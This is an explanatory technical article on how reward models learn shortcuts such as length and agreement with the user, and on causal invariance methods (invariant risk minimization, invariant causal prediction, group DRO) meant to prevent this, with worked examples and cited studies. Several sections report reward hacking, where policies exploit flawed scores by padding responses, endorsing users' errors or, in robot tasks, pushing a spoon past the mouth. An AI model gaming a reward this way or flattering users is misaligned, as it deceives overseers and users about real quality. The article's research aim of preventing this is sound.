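# Causal invariance methods for keeping reward models from learning shortcuts

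## How reward models learn shortcuts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better, then use its scores to pick among a language model's outputs or to train the language model, a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models often reach good accuracy partly by relying on features that merely accompany quality in the training data, such as a response's length or its agreement with the user. Causal invariance methods are training techniques that aim to prevent this by drawing on the statistical theory of cause and effect. Some compare data from different conditions and look for features that predict the raters' choices equally well in all of them. Others penalize any dependence of the score on a named attribute, train on pairs of responses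 that differ only in that attribute, or split the model's internal representation into a part that should affect the score and a part that should not. Much of the evidence comes from text classifiers, and few experiments apply the comparison of conditions directly to language reward models.

### Training on comparisons

Each training example has a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the rater chose and a response y⁻ that the rater rejected. The reward model r is typically a pretrained language model with an extra output layer that produces one number, r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

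P(rater chooses y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average Bradley–Terry loss over the data:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If both responses have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that shifting every score by an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged.

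The loss does not account for why the rater preferred a response. Early in training, when all scores are about equal, putting a little weight on any feature that is stronger on average in chosen responses than in rejected ones will lower the loss, even if the rater ignored that feature.

### Optimizing the score

Developers use the finished reward model mainly in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes a language model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. In the standard form, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, set out, the policy maximizes

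average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this shift. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score.

Searching for responses with high reward-model scores turns up overrated responses along with good ones. If one response in a thousand has a flaw that the reward model scores very highly, a sample of 16 will contain such a response 1.6% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 will contain one 63% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. Reinforcement learning raises the base probability, since each update makes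 high-scoring responses more likely. Reward hacking occurs when a policy's score rises without the improvement that the designer meant the score to measure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. Under best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the β above). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(α − β log d).

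Gao and colleagues also considered a mild explanation, that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold scores were normally distributed and the noise were normal or tightly bounded, the gold score would lag behind the proxy score but never fall. It did fall, so either the noise had a different distribution or the proxies had more systematic errors.

### Length and agreement

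Reward models can make systematic errors when they learn a shortcut, or spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the designer wants rewarded. A model that relies on a shortcut does well on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, but Ye and colleagues expect its accuracy to drop sharply on out-of-distribution (OOD) comparisons, where the shortcut no longer predicts the chosen response.

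Length is the classic example of a shortcut. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied it in *A Long Way to Go*, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains pairs of responses written by a language model, which was given a prompt designed to make one response in each pair worse.

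| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the policy's score gain that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The WebGPT data favors longer responses only slightly, by less than 6 points above chance, yet the reward models' scores follow length closely. Reinforcement learning on that dataset lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens, and almost all of the gain in score came from the added length. How the reward models trained may partly explain this. Their score differences stayed near zero on most examples, and the large differences, whether correct or not, mostly followed length. The models may therefore have learned much of what they did from a few easy examples.

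Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for reaching a target length. On WebGPT, the policy trained this way won 56% of comparisons with the starting model, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour length too.

Length becomes a shortcut when a reward model gives credit for words that add nothing. Longer answers can be justified, because thorough answers with supporting evidence tend to be longer and some users ask for detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges.

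Agreement with the user is harder to detect because it depends on both the prompt and the response. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the rest. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) also measured a bias towards vague responses.

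### Why more data of the same kind does not help

More data does reduce one kind of error, the random mistakes a reward model makes when trained on few comparisons. The proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons; beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rate for the improvement and confirmed it in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. So even when K is large enough not to limit the gain, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

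In both studies the labels came from a gold reward model, so they favoured only the reward they were supposed to reflect. Human labels may also favour other things. Shapira and colleagues analyse the limiting case of unlimited comparisons and a model that can represent any score. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, the fitted scores then reproduce their choice probabilities exactly. If raters pick an agreeing response over a correcting one 60% of the time, the fitted difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of agreement, and collecting more comparisons only makes this estimate more precise. More generally, the fitted scores favour agreement on average when the mean of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response is positive. A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee this, because a few very strong preferences for correction can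 outweigh many weak ones for agreement.

Length is often a problem because the data contain too few pairs that separate its effect from those of other features. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, complete answers are seldom short. If two features always occur together, no number of comparisons can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a great deal of data.

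Combining several reward models is another common remedy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, as one would expect if the members had all learned the same shortcut from the same data.

### Causal vocabulary

Length and agreement can predict the label for different reasons. Causal inference has terms for distinguishing these reasons. In the graphs below, arrows point from cause to effect.

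*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines X as a *cause* of Y if setting X to one value rather than another changes the distribution of Y.

`agreement with the user → rater's choice`

If raters prefer responses that confirm the user's view, agreement with the user is a cause of their choices. It is still a shortcut, because the designer does not want to reward it. A causal invariance method that keeps every stable cause of the label will therefore keep this shortcut.

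An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, which removes the arrows that normally lead into it in the causal graph. Thorough answers tend to be long, so length is normally some evidence of thoroughness. Padding an answer to 400 words is an intervention on its length, so the length is no longer evidence that the answer is thorough.

`before: thoroughness → length`

`after: thoroughness   length := 400 words`

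Optimizing a policy against a reward model changes its responses much as an intervention would. A correlation between length and quality can therefore predict raters' choices well but fail once the policy starts making responses longer without making them better.

A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

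`X → Y ← U`

In an example from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, Y = 3X + U, where U stands for everything else that affects Y and averages zero. If X is 2 and Y is 6.5 in one case, U must be 0.5, so Y would have been 3.5 had X been 1. For a new case with X set to 1, one could say only that Y would average 3. For a reward model, the counterfactual question is what score a given response would have had if only its length had been different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor counterfactually invariant to an attribute if its output would stay the same under every such change. Nobody observes the alternative response, so any test or training method needs a substitute for it.

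A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other.

`jargon in the response ← user's expertise → liking for detail`

In many preference datasets, the same people write the prompts and rate the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and also tend to prefer detailed answers. A reward model fitted to the pooled data may then give answers with jargon higher scores for all users.

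*Selection bias* arises when the rule for including data depends on both variables.

`film genre → film has 100 reviews ← film's rating`

Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. In their example, most romantic comedies reach this number, but only excellent horror films do, so horror is correlated with high ratings in the dataset but not among films in general. Length could become correlated with the label in a preference dataset in the same way if its makers kept only the comparisons on which raters agreed, and raters agreed mostly when the better response was also longer.

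The last distinction, from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), is between causal and anti-causal prediction. *Causal* prediction infers an effect from its cause, while *anti-causal* prediction infers a cause from its effect. Recognizing a handwritten 7 is anti-causal because the writer's intention to write a 7 produced the image.

`causal: text → label`

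`anti-causal: label → text`

Human comparisons run in the causal direction, from text to label, since the rater reads the responses and then chooses. The RLCD data are anti-causal, because the prompt asked for a better or worse response and so fixed the label before the text existed. The direction determines what should carry over to new data. In the causal direction, the probability of a label given the text should stay the same when the mix of texts changes. In the anti-causal direction, the distribution of texts given the label should stay the same, while the best guess at the label changes with how common each label is.

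An *environment* is a part of the data collected under its own conditions, such as data from one website or one group of users. Causal relations should stay the same across environments because they describe the process that produces the labels, while correlations that stem from confounding or selection can change with the mix of users and the rules for including data. Veitch and colleagues' robustness results rely on this assumption, and invariant risk minimization turns it into a training rule by seeking features for which the same predictor is optimal in every environment.

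### An early demonstration with robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), the first systematic study of these failures in reward learning from preferences, used three simulated tasks that involved no language: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward. The researchers mixed varying amounts of random action into an expert policy to produce attempts of varying quality, then used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. They fitted a small neural network to 52,326 such pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and compared the two.

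| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher. In reaching, for instance, the policy that mostly failed scored 45.0, while the one that mostly succeeded scored 3.4. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, which reinforcement learning had optimized as intended.

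In the feeding task, nearly all the training attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. When the spoon is in front of the mouth, the signed difference between their positions ranks attempts in much the same order as the distance between them, and the network learned the signed difference instead of the distance. The policy then pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the learned reward kept rising. In the reaching task, training attempts with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, and the policy learned to fold the arm and spin.

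Tien and colleagues then removed input features that had no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of features removed. In the feeding task, removing them did not help, because the network misused the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Knowing which features are causal therefore does not guarantee that the model will combine them correctly.

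High accuracy did not reveal these failures. With noisy labels, some reward models that reached 99.5% on validation data led to worse policies than models that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%. A direct penalty for moving away from the training distribution made performance even worse. Later work, such as *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), calls the phenomenon reward confusion. The original experiment used short lists of physical measurements as inputs, which are far simpler than text, so it does not show how often language reward models fail in this way. It does show that even a large number of unbiased labels is not enough to prevent this failure when the comparisons cover only part of what a policy can do.

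### Benchmarks for language reward models

The standard tests of language reward models also report accuracy on fixed comparisons, but some make it harder than others to succeed by shortcut. RewardBench pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning, and measures how often the reward model ranks the better one higher. RM-Bench uses pairs whose content differs only subtly and presents the responses in several styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted. In its hard setting, the worse response has the more elaborate style, so a low score suggests that the model relies on style. reWordBench alters RewardBench inputs in ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as by paraphrasing them, and measures how far accuracy falls.

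## How invariant risk minimization works

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) grew out of invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that compares environments to find the causes of a variable. Unlike the older method, IRM can take text as input, because it trains a model instead of testing lists of variables.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, started from a property of causes. If a set of variables contains all the direct causes of Y, and nothing interferes with Y itself, then Y depends on those variables in the same way in every environment. An incomplete set of causes, or a set that includes effects of Y, need not have this property. In the linear version of the method, Y is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, with the same weights and the same noise distribution everywhere. The procedure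 has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, test whether a single regression fits all environments. A fast version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

The third step gives the method its guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes is kept with probability at least 95%. When it is, any variable that appears in every kept subset must be a true cause. The method may miss causes, and with a single environment it returns none, because the empty subset always counts as valid.

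A small example shows how this would work on preference data. Suppose two websites collect comparisons between pairs of responses. In every pair, one response is better and one is longer, and sometimes the same response is both. Raters choose the better response 75% of the time on both sites, but they choose the longer response 90% of the time on the first site and 70% on the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that quality and length are independent given which response won.

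Quality alone passes the test, since it predicts the choice equally well on both sites. Length alone fails, and so do quality and length together. But the empty subset also passes if the sites show the two responses in random order, because the first one then wins half the time on each site and the label has the same distribution on both. No variable appears in every passing subset, so the method returns nothing. This would happen with any comparisons shown in random order. An empty result may be acceptable to a scientist who wants to avoid false causal claims, but it doesn't give a reward model designer the score they need.

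The method has two more drawbacks for reward models. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. Also, a reward model's input is text, which doesn't come as a list of variables that could plausibly be causes.

### The two-level objective

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, replaced the search over subsets with a search over representations. They split a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Φ can be a neural network, so nobody has to name the features in advance. The risk R_e is the average loss in environment e. IRM then solves

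minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

For the usual losses, the constraint requires inputs with the same features to have the same average label in every environment. Unlike the test of Peters and colleagues, it allows the amount of noise to differ between environments, as long as the best prediction stays the same.

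In the example, a reward model could add one weight to a response's score for being the better of the two and another for being the longer. If the model uses only one feature, the weight that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss is the log-odds that the response with that feature wins. For quality, this is log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. The two features are independent given the winner, so the best weights stay the same when the model uses both.

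| Features in Φ | Best weights, first site | Best weights, second site | Does one w suit both sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.10 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Length | 2.20 | 0.85 | No |
| Quality and length | 1.10 and 2.20 | 1.10 and 0.85 | No |
| None | – | – | Yes |

Two representations satisfy the constraint. One has no features, so it gives every response the same score and has a loss of 0.69. The other has quality alone and a loss of 0.56. Because IRM minimizes risk among the representations that satisfy the constraint, it selects quality, whereas invariant causal prediction returns nothing.

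The objective is hard to solve because it has two levels. Checking whether Φ satisfies the constraint requires finding the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment. Each of these searches is itself a training problem, and all of them change whenever Φ changes.

### From the constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty that training can reduce step by step. The distance between w and the best classifier for each environment makes a poor penalty. Suppose that Φ still contains the shortcut, multiplied by a small number c. The best classifier can undo this scaling with a weight proportional to 1/c. As c shrinks, the distance grows without limit, then drops to zero when c is exactly zero, so gradient descent cannot reach the right answer by reducing this penalty.

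The slope of the risk with respect to w works better. It is zero when w is optimal, provided that the loss is convex in w, and it changes smoothly with Φ. It leaves one loophole: making Φ very small and w very large keeps the predictions the same but brings the slope close to zero. Fixing w closes the loophole and costs nothing, since Φ can absorb any change of scale. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that w can even be a single number, fixed at 1. Φ then produces the final score, and w is a dummy multiplier that exists only so that one can take a derivative with respect to it. The result is IRMv1:

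minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ( dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

If the environments are equally large, setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training on the pooled data, called empirical risk minimization (ERM). As λ grows, the solutions approach those that satisfy the slope condition exactly. This condition is weaker than the original constraint because it only checks whether rescaling all the predictions would help, while the original constraint covers every possible change to the classifier. The penalized objective is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

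### The penalty for comparisons

For a reward model, the multiplier w applies to every score. Let D = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) be the score difference between the chosen and the rejected response. Multiplying all scores by w turns D into wD, and the Bradley–Terry loss becomes −log σ(wD). Since the derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), the derivative of the loss with respect to w is −σ(−wD)·D. Setting w = 1, averaging over the comparisons in environment e and squaring gives

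penalty_e = ( E_e[ σ(−D) · D ] )²

The factor σ(−D) is the probability the model gave to the option the rater did not choose. Comparisons the model ranks correctly have a positive D and raise the average, while those it ranks wrongly lower it. If the average is positive, larger score differences would reduce the loss in that environment, so the model is underconfident there; if it is negative, the model is overconfident. The penalty is zero only when the overall scale of the scores is right in every environment.

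Each comparison needs a label for its environment, but the usual practice of pooling and shuffling the data destroys this information. Squaring a noisy average also gives a result that is too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying the averages of two random batches from the same environment. For a reward model, this would mean multiplying the mean of σ(−D)·D in one batch by its mean in the other.

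### The example with numbers

In an equal mix of data from the two sites, the longer response wins 80% of the time. A reward model trained on this mix therefore gives length a weight of log 4 = 1.39 and quality a weight of 1.10. When one response is better and the other is longer, the model always scores the longer one higher.

D then takes one of four values. It is 1.10 + 1.39 = 2.48 when the chosen response is both better and longer, and −2.48 when it is neither. It is −0.29 when the chosen response is only better, and 0.29 when it is only longer. On the first site, these cases make up 67.5%, 2.5%, 7.5% and 22.5% of the comparisons, so

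E₁[ σ(−D) · D ] = 0.129 − 0.057 − 0.012 + 0.028 = 0.087

On the second site the same sum is −0.087. The pooled model is underconfident on the first site, where length is more reliable than the model's weights imply, and overconfident on the second. Multiplying all the scores by 1.42 would minimize the loss on the first site, and multiplying them by 0.75 would minimize it on the second.

| | Pooled rule | Quality-only rule |
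|---|---|---|
| Weight on quality | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Weight on length | 1.39 | 0 |
| Loss, first site | 0.308 | 0.562 |
| Loss, second site | 0.523 | 0.562 |
| Sum of the two penalties | 0.0152 | 0 |
| Average accuracy on the two sites | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy where the longer response wins 10% of the time | 10% | 75% |

The last row describes a new environment in which length has become misleading. The pooled rule collapses there because it follows length in every conflict. But its total training loss is much lower, at 0.831 against 1.125 for the quality-only rule. The penalized objective is the total loss plus λ times the total penalty, so it is lower for the quality-only rule only if

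λ > (1.125 − 0.831) / 0.0152 ≈ 19

Training isn't limited to these two rules, though, and the weights that minimize the objective change gradually with λ:

| λ | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| 3.4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 0.30 |
| no limit | 1.10 | 0 |

Once λ exceeds about 3.4, quality has a larger weight than length and determines the ranking whenever the two conflict. Accuracy is then 75%, the same as with the quality-only rule, in any environment where quality is as reliable as before. But even at λ = 20, a response still gets 0.78 points for being longer. A test that only counts correct rankings would not detect this, but a policy trained on the scores could exploit it by writing longer responses.

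The weight on length never reaches zero at any finite penalty strength λ. Near zero, a small weight reduces the training loss in proportion to its size but adds to the penalty only in proportion to its square, so some small weight always lowers the total loss. Wang, He and Cui (2026) show in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* that some invariance penalties remove a shortcut completely at a finite strength, while others only shrink it. The IRMv1 penalty is in the second group.

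This suggests a large λ, and the sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the prediction error. The usual way to choose λ is by performance on held-out data from the training environments. That would fail in the example, because the pooled rule has both lower loss and higher accuracy on such data, so validation would select λ = 0. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) write in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that nobody knows a principled way to choose λ. They also point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to select their IRMv1 settings for Colored MNIST, their best-known experiment.

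Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits in red or green, has the same structure as the example. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

The example is also a favourable case. Among rules that score responses by a weighted sum of quality and length, only two have zero penalty on both sites: the one that uses quality alone and the one that gives every response the same score. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can learn a rule that uses the shortcut when the stable feature is more reliable, for instance when it agrees with the label 95% of the time. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that, under squared loss, this problem starts when the stable feature's error rate is below about 15%, compared with 25% in the example.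 In the broader analysis in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), IRM often does no better than ordinary training.

### A game between environments

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) pursue the original constraint without a gradient penalty or a λ. They give each environment its own classifier and use the average of these classifiers for every prediction. Training takes the environments in turn, adjusting each one's classifier to reduce the averaged classifier's loss in that environment. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when no such adjustment can reduce any environment's loss.

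Ahuja and colleagues proved that the predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant ones, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. This is because if another classifier did better than the average in one environment, that environment's own classifier could change to make the average equal the better one, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof also covers many nonlinear classifiers, whereas IRMv1 checks only a single multiplier.

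An equilibrium can be hard to find. In the example, if the features include length, the first site's turns push the average weight on length towards 2.20 and the second site's turns push it back towards 0.85. The two classifiers drift further apart and never settle. Ahuja and colleagues saw a similar cycle on images of clothing coloured in the same way as Colored MNIST. Training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the averaged classifier relied on colour, and about 75%, when it mostly did not. They stopped training when accuracy fell below a threshold that they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. This requires knowing that the less accurate phase is better, which is close to knowing that a shortcut exists. On Colored MNIST, one version of the game reached 59.9% test accuracy, against 62.8% for IRMv1, but its results varied much less between runs.

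### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) also divides the training data into parts, but it doesn't look for a predictor that is optimal in all of them. It minimizes the largest loss in any group:

minimize over models: max over groups g of R_g

The effect of minimizing the worst group's loss depends on the groups. If the groups in the example are the two websites, the second site has the higher loss at the solution, so the best weights are those for the second site, 1.10 on quality and 0.85 on length. Length no longer outweighs quality when the two conflict, but its weight is still almost as large. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that, under mild conditions, a model that minimizes the worst environment's loss is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. Such training therefore amounts to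 ordinary training with the environments mixed in different proportions, and any mixture of the two sites makes length look useful. In Ahuja and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, minimizing the worst environment's loss gave a test accuracy of only 15.2%, compared with 10.5% for ordinary training.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form the groups differently, with one for each combination of shortcut and label. For comparisons, one group could contain those the longer response won and the other those the shorter response won. The pooled rule has a loss of 0.20 in the first group and 1.28 in the second. Any weight on length, positive or negative, raises the loss in one of the groups, so minimizing the larger of the two losses gives exactly the quality-only rule, with a loss of 0.56 in both. This method needs no λ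 and would work even with data from a single website.

In return, the designer has to know the shortcut and label it in every training comparison. That is easy for length, which a program can count, but harder for agreement with the user. IRM needs only a record of where each comparison came from. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) points out that IRM does not need shortcut labels, but the environments must differ in how well the shortcut predicts which response wins. If the longer response won 80% of the time on both sites, the best weights would be the same on each, and IRM would not penalize the pooled rule.

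Large neural networks are also a problem for group DRO because they can fit nearly every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimizing the largest loss changes little. Sagawa and colleagues found this on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, contradict it or do neither. Words such as "never" are a shortcut there because they are common in contradictions. Without early stopping, group DRO reached 66.4% test accuracy in its worst group, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. Stopping training early, before the model had fitted every example, raised group DRO to 77.7% but ordinary training only to 66.0%.

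The IRMv1 penalty for comparisons can shrink almost to zero whether a reward model relies on quality or has memorized the data. If the model ranks every training comparison correctly by a margin of D = 10 points, σ(−D)·D is about 0.0005 in every environment.

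## When invariance finds the right features, and when it fails

Invariant risk minimization can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut's relationship to the label changes between training environments while the relationship between the wanted features and the label stays the same. There must also be enough environments, and they must differ in the right ways.

### Conditions on the environments

A regression example from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, shows why the kind of difference matters. To adapt it to ratings, suppose that an answer's quality Q affects its rating Y, and that authors later expand highly rated answers, so that the rating affects the length L:

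`Y = Q + noise with variance v`

`L = Y + noise with variance u`

A regression of Y on quality alone gives quality a weight of 1 on every site. A regression on both variables gives quality a weight of u/(u + v) and length a weight of v/(u + v). Suppose v is 1 on two sites, and u is 1 on the first and 4 on the second. The weight on length is then 0.5 on the first site and 0.2 on the second, so IRM rejects length. But if the sites differ only in how much quality varies, the weights are the same on every site. The regression on both variables then satisfies the IRM constraint and predicts better than quality alone, so IRM selects it, however many such sites there are.

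A relation that holds in all the training environments may still fail elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues proved that almost any two environments are enough to reveal every invariant representation if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters that distinguish the environments. Analytic functions are so smooth that their behaviour on a small interval fixes their behaviour everywhere. Continuous functions don't guarantee this. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a feature's error rate is 10% over the first quarter of the range of environments and changes after that. Even infinitely many training environments from the first quarter would not reveal the change.

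A feature can also become useless in a new environment even though its link to the label stays the same. Kamath and colleagues constructed two features, each with a stable link to the label, that no invariant predictor can combine. IRM selects the one with the lower training loss. In some new environments that feature is almost always zero, so a model that relies on it does hardly better than a constant prediction.

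### How many environments linear models need

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski derived how many environments IRM needs under a simple model of the data. The label y is +1 with a fixed probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the features follow normal distributions:

wanted features: z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²)

shortcut features: z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²)

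The means and variance of the wanted features are the same in every environment, while those of the shortcuts depend on the environment e. The learner sees only an input x = f(z_c, z_e), from which it could in principle recover all the features. It has unlimited data from each environment, so there is no sampling error.

The model suits comparisons well. Let y be +1 if the first response wins and -1 if the second wins, and let each feature be the first response's value minus the second's. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of y and of every feature, so the features have opposite means under the two labels, as in the model.

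For a single feature with mean ±m and variance s, the best weight is 2m/s. A combination of shortcuts therefore passes the IRM test if its ratio of mean to variance is the same in every environment, even when no single shortcut would pass. Suppose that length and heavy formatting both have variance 1 and are independent given the label:

| | Mean of length | Mean of formatting | Best weight on their sum |
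|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Site 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Site 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With only the first two sites, the sum of length and formatting looks invariant, and a predictor that uses it picks the winner 86% of the time on both. If quality has a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 1, a predictor that uses quality picks the winner only 75% of the time. The shortcut predictor therefore has a lower training error than the one the designer wants, but its accuracy would fall to 14% if both shortcuts reversed. Once the third site is added, neither the sum nor any other combination of the two shortcuts has the same best weight on every site.

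The general proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Each environment gives one equation for the weights of the combination, and there are d_e unknown weights, one per shortcut dimension. If the number of environments E is at most d_e and their means are linearly independent, a solution exists. Adding the resulting combination to the wanted features satisfies the constraint and lowers the risk, so IRM prefers it. If E is greater than d_e, the equations can all hold only by coincidence, and IRM otherwise recovers exactly the wanted features. With one shortcut, two environments are enough, which agrees with the quality-and-length example.

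Invariance can require many training environments when there are many shortcuts. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated how many environments it takes before a predictor that uses only shortcuts stops beating the invariant one. With unit variances, it took about d_e − d_c environments, where d_e is the number of shortcut dimensions and d_c is the number of wanted ones. With 100 shortcut dimensions and 10 wanted ones, that would be about 90 environments.

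They also trained IRM on simulated data with three wanted and six shortcut dimensions. The wanted features gave 71.9% accuracy and the shortcuts 99.8%. With fewer than six environments, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training when the shortcuts reversed. With more than six, it came close to the ideal invariant predictor, and with exactly six it occasionally did so. These results required careful tuning of the penalty and learning rate. Without it, IRM often ended at the same solution as ordinary training.

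### Why anti-causal data can work

The model of Rosenfeld and colleagues draws the label first and the features second, so it is anti-causal, yet IRM can succeed on it. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the label from the wanted features:

log-odds = (2μ_c/σ_c²) · z_c + log( η / (1 − η) )

The optimal predictor depends on how the features are distributed for each label and how common each label is. If neither changes between environments, the same predictor is optimal in all of them, regardless of the direction of causation between features and label.

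If the class proportions did change, IRM could reject even the wanted features. If 50% of labels were positive in one environment and 90% in another, the log-odds would be higher by log 9, or 2.20, in the second, so no single classifier would be optimal in both. This could happen with approval ratings of single responses if users of one site approved of nearly everything. Showing comparisons in random order avoids the problem, because η is then one half in every environment and the second term is zero. IRM could therefore suit even anti-causal data such as RLCD, as long as better responses differ from worse ones in the same wanted ways in every environment.

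### Nonlinear representations

Counting equations no longer works when the representation can be any function, because such a function can treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues used this to construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but relies on shortcuts elsewhere.

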